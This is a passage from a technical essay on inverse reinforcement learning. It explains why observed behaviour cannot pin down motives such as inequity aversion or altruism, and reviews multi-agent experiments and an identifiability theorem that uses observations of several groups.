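| State | Action | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Long-run value, plain | Long-run value, shaped |
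|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Keep | 1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| Even | Share | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Ahead | Keep | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | Share | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The long-run values assume that A makes the best choice every week afterwards. In both versions and both states, keeping the money has a long-run value exactly 1 higher than sharing it, so A keeps it, or with Boltzmann noise ($\beta = 1$) keeps it about 2.7 times as often as sharing it. Yet the shaped rewards look like those of a person who strongly dislikes being ahead. This person gains 9 by sharing when ahead and loses 9 by keeping the money when even. They keep it anyway because they would lose 1 every week they stayed even.

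Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the rewards that fit a given policy. For a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ they are

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ is a different guess about how much the person values being in each state. Setting it to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward from earlier, which reproduces behavior without explaining it. Counting the unknowns shows why observation can't settle $v$. With two states and two actions there are four rewards to find, but A's behavior supplies only two independent numbers, the probability of keeping the money in each state. In general, one number stays free for every state. Someone who never made mistakes would reveal even less, since a reward that is the same for every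 action makes all behavior optimal and so fits anything.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to problems with continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the observed person never reaches. If A has never had a chance to cheat B unnoticed, A's behavior puts no limit on how rewarding A would find it.

### The same environment and a new one

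This ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, all rewards that fit the person's behavior put the possible policies in the same order, provided the machine acts in the environment where it learned. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that these rewards also agree on how much better one policy is than another. Under both versions in the example, always keeping the money is worth 10 more than always sharing it. A machine that only had to advise A about the weekly money could use either version.

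Now suppose that A, who is ahead, meets a stranger once and can share some money with no later consequences. Keeping the money scores 1 under both rewards, but sharing scores 0 under the plain reward and 9 under the shaped one, so only the shaped reward leads A to share. The two rewards can also lead to different choices when A becomes less patient. Under the plain reward A keeps the money whatever the discount factor, but under the shaped reward A starts to share when the factor falls below 0.8. If the potential were 200 instead of 10, a fall from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to make A share.

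Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, if the discount factor or how the environment works differs at all from what the learner observed, the rewards that fit the behavior include some that are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. In one example, an agent walks on slippery ground, where a step to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, up and right, or down and right. The average reward is 1 if each result earns 1, and also if each diagonal earns 2 and going straight right earns −1. If steps to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, the agent behaves identically under both schemes. On dry ground, where every step goes straight, an agent with the second scheme would turn around and walk left.

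B's reactions are part of A's environment, so that environment changes when A gets a new partner, when a new rule sets who may refuse, or when a machine gains new powers. The theorems describe the worst reward functions that fit the observed behavior. A learner may happen to pick a better one, but there is no way to tell from its data whether it has.

More varied data can help identify a person's reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that needs fewer demonstrations. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the ones that should most reduce its remaining uncertainty.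 Both results assume that the person's reward stays the same across environments. This is doubtful for social motives, because Blanco and colleagues found that a parameter measured in one game often failed to predict the same person's choices in another.

### Concern for B or a taste of A's own

Another ambiguity is whose welfare a reward represents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models each person's reward as an *intrinsic reward* for their own welfare, plus the intrinsic rewards of others multiplied by an *altruism level*. With two people, A and B, A maximizes $r_A + \lambda r_B$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their intrinsic rewards and $\lambda$ is A's altruism level. If $\lambda$ is 0, A is selfish; if it is 1, A values B's welfare as much as A's own; and if it is negative, A wants B to do badly.

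Now pick any other altruism level $\lambda'$. Split $\lambda r_B$ into two parts, $(\lambda - \lambda')\,r_B$ and $\lambda' r_B$, and count the part with the difference as A's own welfare:

$$r_A + \lambda r_B = \big[\,r_A + (\lambda - \lambda')\, r_B\,\big] + \lambda' r_B$$

Both sides are equal for every state and action, so they predict the same behavior. A learner can relabel any amount of A's concern for B as A's own taste unless something restricts what A's intrinsic reward can depend on.

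For example, A regularly cooks dinner for B. The meal is worth 5 to B, and A's behavior implies that cooking it is worth 1 more to A, all things considered, than not cooking.

| A's altruism level | Cooking's effect on A's own welfare | Altruism level × 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A may be a devoted friend who hates cooking, a selfish person who enjoys it, or a mildly spiteful person who enjoys it a lot. B's choices may reveal how much B values the meal, but they don't show which motive A has, because the equation holds for any value. If B also cares about A, B's intrinsic reward needs a matching adjustment, which is possible unless the product of the two new altruism levels is 1.

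Relabeling is harder to undo than potential shaping. A change in A's patience, or in how likely the meal is to burn, affects all four rows alike, but a change of partner affects them differently. If A cooks for C, who values the meal at only 1, an A with an altruism level of 0.6 gets −2 + 0.6 = −1.4 and stops cooking, while a selfish A who enjoys cooking continues.

Villin and Dimitrakakis limit relabeling by assuming that each person's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that person's own action. Under this assumption, A's intrinsic reward can't include B's welfare if that welfare depends on what B does. They consider the assumption mild because the state can be defined to include anything that depends on several people's actions. But A's intrinsic reward can then depend on those things too. For example, if the state includes whether B has eaten, A may simply like states in which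 B has eaten. They also prove that potential shaping remains possible even when the learner knows everyone's altruism level. Their remedy for both problems is to observe people in different groups.

Inequity aversion can also be relabeled as one of A's tastes, because the Fehr–Schmidt penalty for being ahead depends on both players' payoffs, and A's welfare may depend on B's payoff. A defender of the whole-history reply could say that the total is right under either label, which is enough for a machine that serves only A and deals only with B. But a machine that has to divide a household's chores fairly needs the right label, because A has a claim to something in return if cooking lowers A's welfare by 2, and no such claim if it raises A's welfare by 1.

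### Motive or mistake

The ambiguities so far arise even when people's only mistakes are random. Suppose instead that A and B are paid 10 dollars for equal work, A gives B 3 dollars, and B says nothing. B may have made an error by forgetting some of the hours B worked. B may believe on principle that friends shouldn't haggle. Or B may be deferring to A because A's good opinion matters more to B than the missing 2 dollars. A machine looking after B's affairs should point out an error, but B might resent a claim for the money that went against B's principles. If B is deferring to A, the machine would have to decide whether to serve B's wish to please A or help B overcome it.

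*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce it, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function. The person might want exactly what they get and be good at getting it, want nothing and act this way regardless, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action for getting it. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because each reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces what the person does in all of them.

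Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify what B wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must generate B's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior. The three odd explanations of B need only that program and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how much B forgets, whom B gives in to, and when. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which B wants the reverse and the planner pursues the reverse of what B wants, because the two programs are about the same length.

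The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how detailed human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which a favored explanation is very short. The mirror-image problem doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't recover what B wants.

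The same behavior can also fit ordinary motives that are exact opposites. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in practice we could find out by watching Alice when she knew Bob's cards, but argue that this would work only because we already assume a great deal about how people think.

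Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People regularly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a learner would need only a few. One such assumption might be that people who change their choice after learning a relevant fact were mistaken before. If B asks for the 2 dollars after seeing the time sheet, the learner can then attribute B's earlier silence to forgetting. Without the assumption, the learner couldn't rule out that B gives in to whoever raised the subject last.

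Such assumptions are uncontroversial when a person drops a cup but contentious when a person fails to claim a fair share, because people disagree about whether that is a mistake. B's preferences over histories may well include fairness, as the whole-history reply maintains, but what a machine learns about them will partly depend on its designers' views about when people should stand up for themselves.

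Economists often rely on an *anchor action*, whose reward they assume is known in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains how this removes the ambiguity from potential shaping. A researcher can use the ratio between two choice probabilities to calculate how much better or worse an action is than the anchor. The anchor's known reward and the probability of choosing it determine the long-run value of each state, and the other rewards follow. In John Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine. In the weekly money example, knowing that keeping the money has a reward of 1 in both states would rule out the shaped version and every other alternative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the idea by letting a researcher fix an average reward in each state instead, for example from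 records of how patients did under standard care.

The usual anchor gives doing nothing a reward of zero. For B, this assumes that silence has no value in itself, which is part of what the learner is trying to find out. Suppose B stays silent three times as often as B asks for the 2 dollars. With $\beta = 1$ and each dollar worth 1, silence must be worth 1.1 more to B than asking. If silence is worth 0, asking must cause 3.1 of discomfort. If asking is painless, silence must be worth 3.1, perhaps as a matter of principle. Both explanations fit B's behavior perfectly. Kang describes the anchor as a normalization that doesn't restrict the preferences a model can represent, so observations in a single setting can't show that it is wrong. But the two explanations predict different reactions to a machine that could ask for B, since B would be glad to use it if asking is unpleasant but not if B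 values silence.

Another way to identify rewards is to assume that they depend only on states and not on actions. According to Kang, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is designed to separate reward from potential, needs this assumption and three others, including that nothing in the environment happens by chance. Relying only on states is a serious limitation for anyone interested in rights, because rewards can then distinguish a gift from a theft only if the state records the past.

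### A wrong model of the chooser

Every method described here needs a model of how people turn rewards into choices, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate worked out how much error the common models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. If the machine only needs the best policy for the environment where it learned, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of mistakes. The machine can rank all the other policies correctly only if the person really chooses as the Boltzmann model describes, although its value for $\beta$ can be wrong.

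Any of these models can infer the wrong motive if it is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the consequences of the person's actions. Suppose A spends 4 dollars on B today and gets 5 back next month. If A's monthly discount factor is 0.9, the 5 dollars are worth 4.5 today, and A has made a small profit. A learner that puts the factor at 0.5 would value them at 2.5, calculate a loss of 1.5, and infer that A cares about B. Overestimating the factor would make real generosity look like investment. All the standard models also assume that the discount factor is constant, but a large body of behavioral research suggests that it isn't.

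A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which such errors were sometimes catastrophic. If B would have lost the job by asking for the 2 dollars, B could not both ask and keep the job, so B's silence is poor evidence of deference or principle.

How much damage wrong models do in practice is less clear, because the theorems show only that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, not how often it does. One theorem, about small disturbances in the observed behavior, relies on people who are nearly indifferent among all their options, and Skalse and Abate admit that such people are probably rare. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors but better models reduced them. However, a good fit is weak evidence that a model is right, because with the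 log-probability reward, the Boltzmann model fits any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring.

### Acting without knowing the motive

Sometimes a machine can act well without knowing which motive explains the behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible set*. They point out that most existing methods pick a reward from this set arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one. They propose choosing the option whose worst loss across the set is smallest. The table uses invented losses, which measure how far each option falls short of the best thing the machine could have done for B.

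| What the machine does | Loss if B forgot the hours | Loss if B acted on principle | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the 2 dollars | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says nothing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks B first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking B is the robust choice. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst loss that remains, here 0.5, the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. Uninformativeness depends on the task as much as on the evidence. If the machine only had to predict whether B would stay silent next time, the same observations might be enough. If the task is to name a single reward function, the most robust answer may lie outside the feasible set. A reward function that compromises between forgetting and principle could minimize the worst error without explaining what B did.

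This approach helps only if other assumptions have already made the feasible set reasonably small. If the set contains every reward that some planner could turn into B's behavior, it contains both B's wishes and their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, in this situation, any policy the machine follows will have at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward in the set.

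Caution also favors some people over others. If the machine cannot ask, its robust choice is to say nothing, which has a worst-case loss of 2. It would say nothing in every case like B's, so everyone who had merely forgotten their hours would keep getting 3 dollars for half the work.

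## What do artificial agents built to dislike inequality show?

If a learner infers that B kept quiet about the 2 dollars on principle, nobody can check that inference against B's actual motive. An artificial agent's motive is known because a programmer wrote it down. Researchers can therefore see what behavior a known motive produces and how much of the motive an observer could infer. The best-known examples are the agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). These agents "dislike" inequality only in the sense that a formula subtracts points from their reward when shares are unequal.

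### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares what people get from a single decision. In a game with hundreds of steps, A may eat an apple now and B may eat one ten steps later. A step-by-step comparison would put A ahead and then B ahead, although they have had the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore keep a *trace* for every agent, a running total of its rewards in which older rewards count for less:

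$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is agent $j$'s reward at step $t$, $e_j^t$ is its trace, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a number the designers choose to set how fast the past fades. (It is not the altruism level, which had the same symbol.) Agent $i$ then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

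where $u_i^t$ is the reward after the fairness penalties and $N$ is the number of agents. As in the money games, $\alpha$ is the weight on being behind and $\beta$ the weight on being ahead.

The strongest results came with an $\alpha$ of 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05. These numbers aren't comparable with the estimates for people, because an agent is penalized at every step for as long as the gap lasts. Suppose there are five agents, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, and nobody has eaten yet. If A eats an apple worth 1 point, a $\beta$ of 0.05 means A loses 0.05 points on that step, 0.045 on the next, and 0.5 in total if nobody else eats. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, the losses add up to the full value of the apple. Another agent with an $\alpha$ of 5 loses 1.25 points on the first step.

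### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In *Cleanup*, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river away from the orchard, and they stop growing once waste covers 40 percent of the river. Every episode begins with too much waste for apples to grow. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing for it and must leave the orchard. Each agent does best by eating while others clean, but if they all wait for others to clean, no apples grow.

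*Harvest* requires restraint instead of work. An apple is more likely to grow back if other apples are close by. The chance is 5 percent per step with at least three apples nearby, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none, so a patch the agents pick bare never recovers. In both games, agents can also fine one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, a group of five agents that disliked being ahead earned a much larger total without relying on fines, and two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. But most of the group had to dislike being ahead, because selfish agents could exploit the ones that cleaned. Disliking being behind did not help in Cleanup.

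In Harvest, agents that disliked being ahead of others helped only a little, even when all five had this aversion. An aversion to being behind helped a great deal, and one agent with it among the five was enough, because it fined the agents that overharvested. The orchard lasted longer, but the group lost a large part of its earnings to the fines.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the same kind of agent with a different learning algorithm, using five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest. The table gives average points per episode over eight training runs. Its last row is for agents that gain reward when the others' average trace rises.

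| What the agents care about | Cleanup, whole group | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Own reward and inequality | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
| Own reward and others' gains | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |

The benefit in Cleanup held up, but the benefit in Harvest did not. The group's total in Harvest varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent interval from about −6,500 to 2,600, and only fines can push it that far below zero. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also found that inequity-averse agents performed poorly in the four-agent versions of both games. Inequity aversion can therefore produce cooperation, depending on the number of agents, the layout of the game and the training method.

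### Learning sooner or wanting something else

Hughes and colleagues explain their results partly by what the agents could learn. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples at once and suffers much later, when nothing grows back. Agents that learn by trial and error find it hard to connect the two. Inequity aversion makes the consequences more immediate. The penalty for being ahead starts as soon as an agent pulls ahead, and agents that have fallen behind can fine it while it is still overharvesting. In Cleanup, the quickest way to reduce the penalty for being ahead is to clean, which gives the others more to eat. In Harvest, that penalty is a poor guide to how much restraint is needed, because the right amount depends on how the apples are arranged, which keeps changing.

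They tested this explanation by delaying the penalties. In Cleanup, disliking being ahead no longer helped, and in Harvest, the agents that disliked being behind no longer policed the others effectively. The late penalties still applied to the same inequality, so the delay changed what the agents learned much more than what the designers rewarded. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer would probably have concluded that only the agents with prompt penalties cared about fairness.

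Mohamed and colleagues note that a social term, unlike potential shaping, can change which policy is best, so the penalties do more than speed up learning. But one of their controls shows that behavior can change considerably even when the best policy does not. They added a multiple of each agent's own trace to its reward, with no information about the other agents. Each apple then keeps adding smaller and smaller amounts to the reward at later steps. This multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, except near the end of an episode, so the agents' goal is practically the same as before. Yet in Harvest the agents behaved in a way that an observer could easily have mistaken for consideration. They left more apples for later, the group's total rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent did better than in any other group trained for that game.

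Behavior can also continue after the rewards that produced it are removed. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), agents were trained with rewards that depended, to randomly varying degrees, on one another's rewards. They still reciprocated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after the experimenters removed that dependence.

### The same orchard with a different past

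Two games of Cleanup can have apples and agents in the same positions, even though A has just eaten five apples in one game and B has in the other. A's penalty for being ahead differs between the two games, so no reward function of the visible scene alone can express it. Hughes and colleagues deal with this by showing every agent all the reward traces, which makes the relevant past part of the present state. An observer who saw only the orchard might see A eat in one game and hold back in the other, and a Boltzmann model would treat the difference as noise.

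In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that fairness often depends on the history of a process, and that one often has to assess it during the process as well as at the end. This partly supports the whole-history reply, since a full history contains everything needed to compute a trace, but a learner still has to find out which parts of the history matter to the agent. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) recommends discounting the past, as traces do, because remembering everything can be computationally infeasible and ignoring the past misses long-term inequity. But discounting is a substantive view of fairness, since it gives older events less weight. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, an apple from 50 steps ago counts about half a percent as much as one from the current step.

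Traces also record what agents received, not what they did. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even though its work will soon fill the orchard with apples it can eat. Mohamed and colleagues found that with a strong penalty for being ahead, their agents stopped eating altogether, probably because anyone who ate seemed far ahead of the cleaners. They then tried agents that estimate one another's rewards and add a forecast of what each will earn next. The forecast doubled the group's total in Cleanup. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, have agents compare only the rewards they expect from now on, so these agents can disagree with the others about who is ahead even though all of them care about equality.

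The length of the agents' record also matters. In a third game, *Escape Room*, three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 points each. The traces restart with every episode, and in the groups that solved the game, the same three agents pulled the lever every time. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record that carried over between episodes, the agents shared the lever-pulling, but the group lost about a quarter of its best possible total because they often failed to coordinate on who should pull. A successful episode looks the same whether agents take turns or the same three always pull, so an observer would need to watch many episodes to tell the difference.

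### Similar behavior from different motives

In Mohamed and colleagues' Escape Room experiments, agents that gained when others gained and agents that only disliked being ahead both reached the best possible total of 17 points in every run. With either motive, three agents gave up points and two left, so an observer could not tell from the outcome which motive the agents had.

Even selfishness can be hard to distinguish from a preference for equality. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target angle for how rewards should be divided. A target of 0 degrees means the agent gets everything, 45 degrees means equal shares, and 90 degrees means the others get everything. In Cleanup, groups of selfish agents averaged −10 points and groups of equal-sharing agents averaged 1. In a version of Harvest,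 the averages were 588 and 666. One likely reason for the similar scores is that shares are already fairly equal when everyone grabs as much as they can or nobody has anything, so an agent that responds only to inequality has little to correct.

The same motive can also produce opposite behavior. When every agent in a group had the 90-degree target, most did the work and a few specialized in collecting the rewards, because somebody had to receive what the others wanted to give away. Similarly, the five agents in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup experiment had the same aversion to being ahead, but two of them did most of the cleaning. An observer who judged each agent by its own actions would call some generous and others selfish.

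Restraint can also be misleading. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) gave five Harvest agents half a point per apple and another five a point and a half. With inequity aversion, the agents on the lower reward fell so far behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. A penalty for having less caused this behavior, which could be mistaken for generosity. A thriving orchard is also poor evidence of restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on Harvest in which agents could temporarily remove one another from play. The apples lasted because agents learned to exclude their rivals, not because they held back.

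Partners can make a selfish agent behave well, too. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained "imitators" to match how nicely another agent, the "innovator", behaves. In one version, the imitator learns to score the niceness of each action:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the imitator's expected future reward when the innovator is in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected future reward once the innovator takes action $a$. An action scores as nice if it leaves the imitator better off than expected. The imitator adds up the scores of the innovator's actions, giving older actions less weight, and does the same for its own actions. It then loses reward according to the square of the difference between the two totals. Unlike the reward traces, these totals track what the agents did to one another. The scores were sensible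 in a simple game where a player loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of that player's color. On average, the imitator scored that action −0.35 and other actions close to zero.

The innovator in these experiments cared only about its own reward. It played Cleanup with four imitators and learned to lead regular trips to clean the river, because the imitators would follow and everyone would then have more apples. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of this innovator together without imitators and let them go on learning, the copies soon cleaned much less, even though their reward function had not changed.

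Behavior carries some information about motives, and it can reveal a good deal in a well-chosen setting. When McKee and colleagues mixed agents with different target angles in one population, those with higher angles cleaned more of the river and were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch. Hughes and colleagues also built two-player games in which an agent could press a button to change the other's supply of apples. In one, the button sent all the agent's uneaten apples to the other player. In another, it destroyed the apples of a player who had started with twice as many. Selfish agents pressed neither button. Agents that disliked being ahead gave apples away, and agents that disliked being behind destroyed the richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it. Like dictator games, these games include an option that a selfish agent has no reason to choose. Ordinary play in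 Cleanup or Harvest may never include such an option.

### A test nobody seems to have run

Since the designers know each agent's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, they could test an inference method by giving it only the agents' behavior and checking whether it recovers those values. No published study appears to have done this with inequity-averse agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis come closest in subject, since they infer altruism levels. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (2023) applies this kind of test to a different problem. It tests whether reward functions can be recovered from 16 recorded runs in which a simulated medic and explorer work together to rescue victims.

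A test with inequity-averse agents would be most informative if it changed their partners and included agents whose behavior is misleading. For example, it could include the selfish innovator that cleans the river because imitators will follow, and an altruistic agent (one with a 90-degree target) that collects apples while the others work. An observer who saw each agent only in its original group would probably mistake the selfish agent for the altruistic one.

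## Can an observer recover concern for others from play?

An observer who sees A cook dinner for B every week can't tell whether A cares about B or likes cooking, because any amount of concern for B can be relabeled as a taste of A's own. Seeing A with someone else can help. Suppose the observer knows that a meal is worth 5 to B and 1 to C. With Boltzmann noise ($\beta = 1$), A cooks for B about 2.7 times as often as not, so cooking for B must be worth 1 more to A than not cooking. A cooks for C only about a quarter as often as not, so cooking for C must be worth −1.4. If $w$ is the effect of cooking on A's own welfare and $\lambda$ is A's altruism level, then

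$$w + 5\lambda = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w + \lambda = -1.4$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\lambda = 0.6$ and $w = -2$, so A dislikes cooking and does it out of concern for B.

Usually the observer doesn't know what the meal is worth to B and C and has to infer it from their behavior, which may also be partly altruistic. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees people in enough different groups can work out everyone's intrinsic rewards and altruism levels together.

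### The multiple-group theorem

In their model, $n$ agents play a game together. In state $s$, with each agent $k$ taking action $a_k$, the total reward of agent $i$ is

$$R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's intrinsic reward and $\lambda_i$ multiplies the average intrinsic reward of the others. Since B's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and on B's own action, A can help B only by changing the situation B will face next, for example by leaving an onion within B's reach. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that play has settled into a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each agent is a Boltzmann chooser who correctly anticipates how the others behave.

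With only one group, potential shaping still leaves the rewards ambiguous. Replacing B with C is like changing the environment, because C reacts differently and the same action by A leads to different states. A shaped reward that explained A's behavior with B will usually fail to explain it with C.

Under the theorem, an observer who sees each of $n+1$ agents in two sufficiently different groups can identify every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups are enough for a game of any size, because the observer can leave out a different agent each time. In a two-player game, the groups are the pairs AB, AC and BC.

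"Sufficiently different" means satisfying what the paper calls a rank condition. Potential shaping adds one unknown number per state, so observing A in two groups leaves two unknowns per state. A's intrinsic reward is the same in both groups, and this requirement must determine all of the unknowns except one, which only adds a constant to A's reward everywhere.

The condition fails if A's partners all react in the same way or don't react at all. So a dictator game with a series of different recipients would not satisfy it, and neither would the dinners, where B and C only eat. The observer could solve the dinner example only because it already knew what the meal was worth to each of them.

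An observer who sees enough groups will probably detect an error in its estimate of A's altruism, $\lambda$. Suppose the estimate is too high. To keep predicting A's behavior, the observer would have to subtract some of B's welfare from A's intrinsic reward when A plays with B, and some of C's welfare when A plays with C. No single intrinsic reward fits both cases if B and C want different things. The observer could adjust its estimates of what B and C want, but then it would mispredict what they do when they play with each other.

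The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of how the agents behave, which would take unlimited data. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer can't always choose agents who satisfy it. They therefore recommend collecting data from whatever groups are available and tracking the remaining uncertainty.

### Estimating altruism from records of play

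The methods are Bayesian, meaning they start with a range of guesses and give more weight to those that fit the data. At first, every altruism level in the allowed range gets equal weight, and intrinsic rewards near zero get more weight than larger ones. A direct method computes the equilibrium that each guess would produce and how likely the recorded actions would be in it. This takes a lot of computation and assumes that the agents are in equilibrium.

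The method they prefer first estimates each agent's policy in each group, with no assumption about motives. It then weighs each guess $R$ about the rewards by how well it fits the estimated policies $\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \pi) \propto P(R)\, e^{-c\,\Delta_R(\pi)}$$

$P(R)$ is the guess's starting weight. $\Delta_R(\pi)$ is the gap between what the agents do and what Boltzmann choosers with those rewards would do in response to one another, and $c$ sets how heavily that gap counts. Weights from different groups multiply, so a guess that fits one group but not another loses most of its weight.

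Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the methods on simulated agents whose altruism levels they had set. In one test, four agents played randomly generated games in groups of three. The games had 512 states, and the altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. The learner received 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. The table gives squared errors on a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing.

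| Test | Altruism error, several groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, preferred method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Random games, direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Cooking game, preferred method | 0.008 | 0.076 |

If the random guesses are spread evenly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 in the random games means the estimates typically missed by about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 means they missed by about 2.4. Using several groups clearly helped. But even though a miss of 0.6 is small on that scale, an observer could still confuse a selfish A with the A who gives something up to cook for B.

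The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, perhaps because its starting assumptions suited these games. It was less reliable in games with four players, where its estimates got worse with more data. In those games, six agents could form 15 groups, and as few as five groups removed much of the ambiguity. Adding more groups did not always help, because the total number of recorded runs was fixed, so each group supplied fewer.

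### When a kinder partner does harm

In the cooking game, three simulated chefs worked in a kitchen two at a time. One wanted to deliver dishes, one wanted to cook them, and one wanted both. They were all selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the recorded play to infer what each chef wanted, then replaced one chef with an AI partner. The partner pursued the replaced chef's inferred intrinsic reward plus the remaining chef's inferred intrinsic reward multiplied by whatever altruism level the experimenters chose.

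When the learner had seen all three pairs, a higher setting made the partner more helpful. The remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards, even though the learner had never seen a kind chef. When an existing method called MAMQL was used, which had seen only one pair, a higher setting did not help the remaining chef and sometimes did harm.

If a learner mistakes a person's motives, an AI partner meant to help that person can end up hindering them. Suppose a chef wants to cook but often blocks the pot to annoy a colleague. A learner that overlooks the hostility may infer that the chef likes the pot to stay empty. If the experimenters then tell the AI partner to be very kind to the chef, it will keep the pot empty. Giving more weight to the chef's supposed wishes would leave the chef even less able to cook.

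The additional pairs seem to have mattered more than the algorithm. With only one pair, the preferred method's altruism error was 0.076, about the same as MAMQL's 0.080. Even the error of 0.008 with three pairs corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, if random guesses again cover the range from −5 to 5. That is slightly more than the whole range of the chefs' true levels, so the learner could tell that the chefs were nearly selfish, but probably not which was the most hostile. The partner worked well mainly because the learner had a good estimate of what each chef wanted.

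### How far the result reaches

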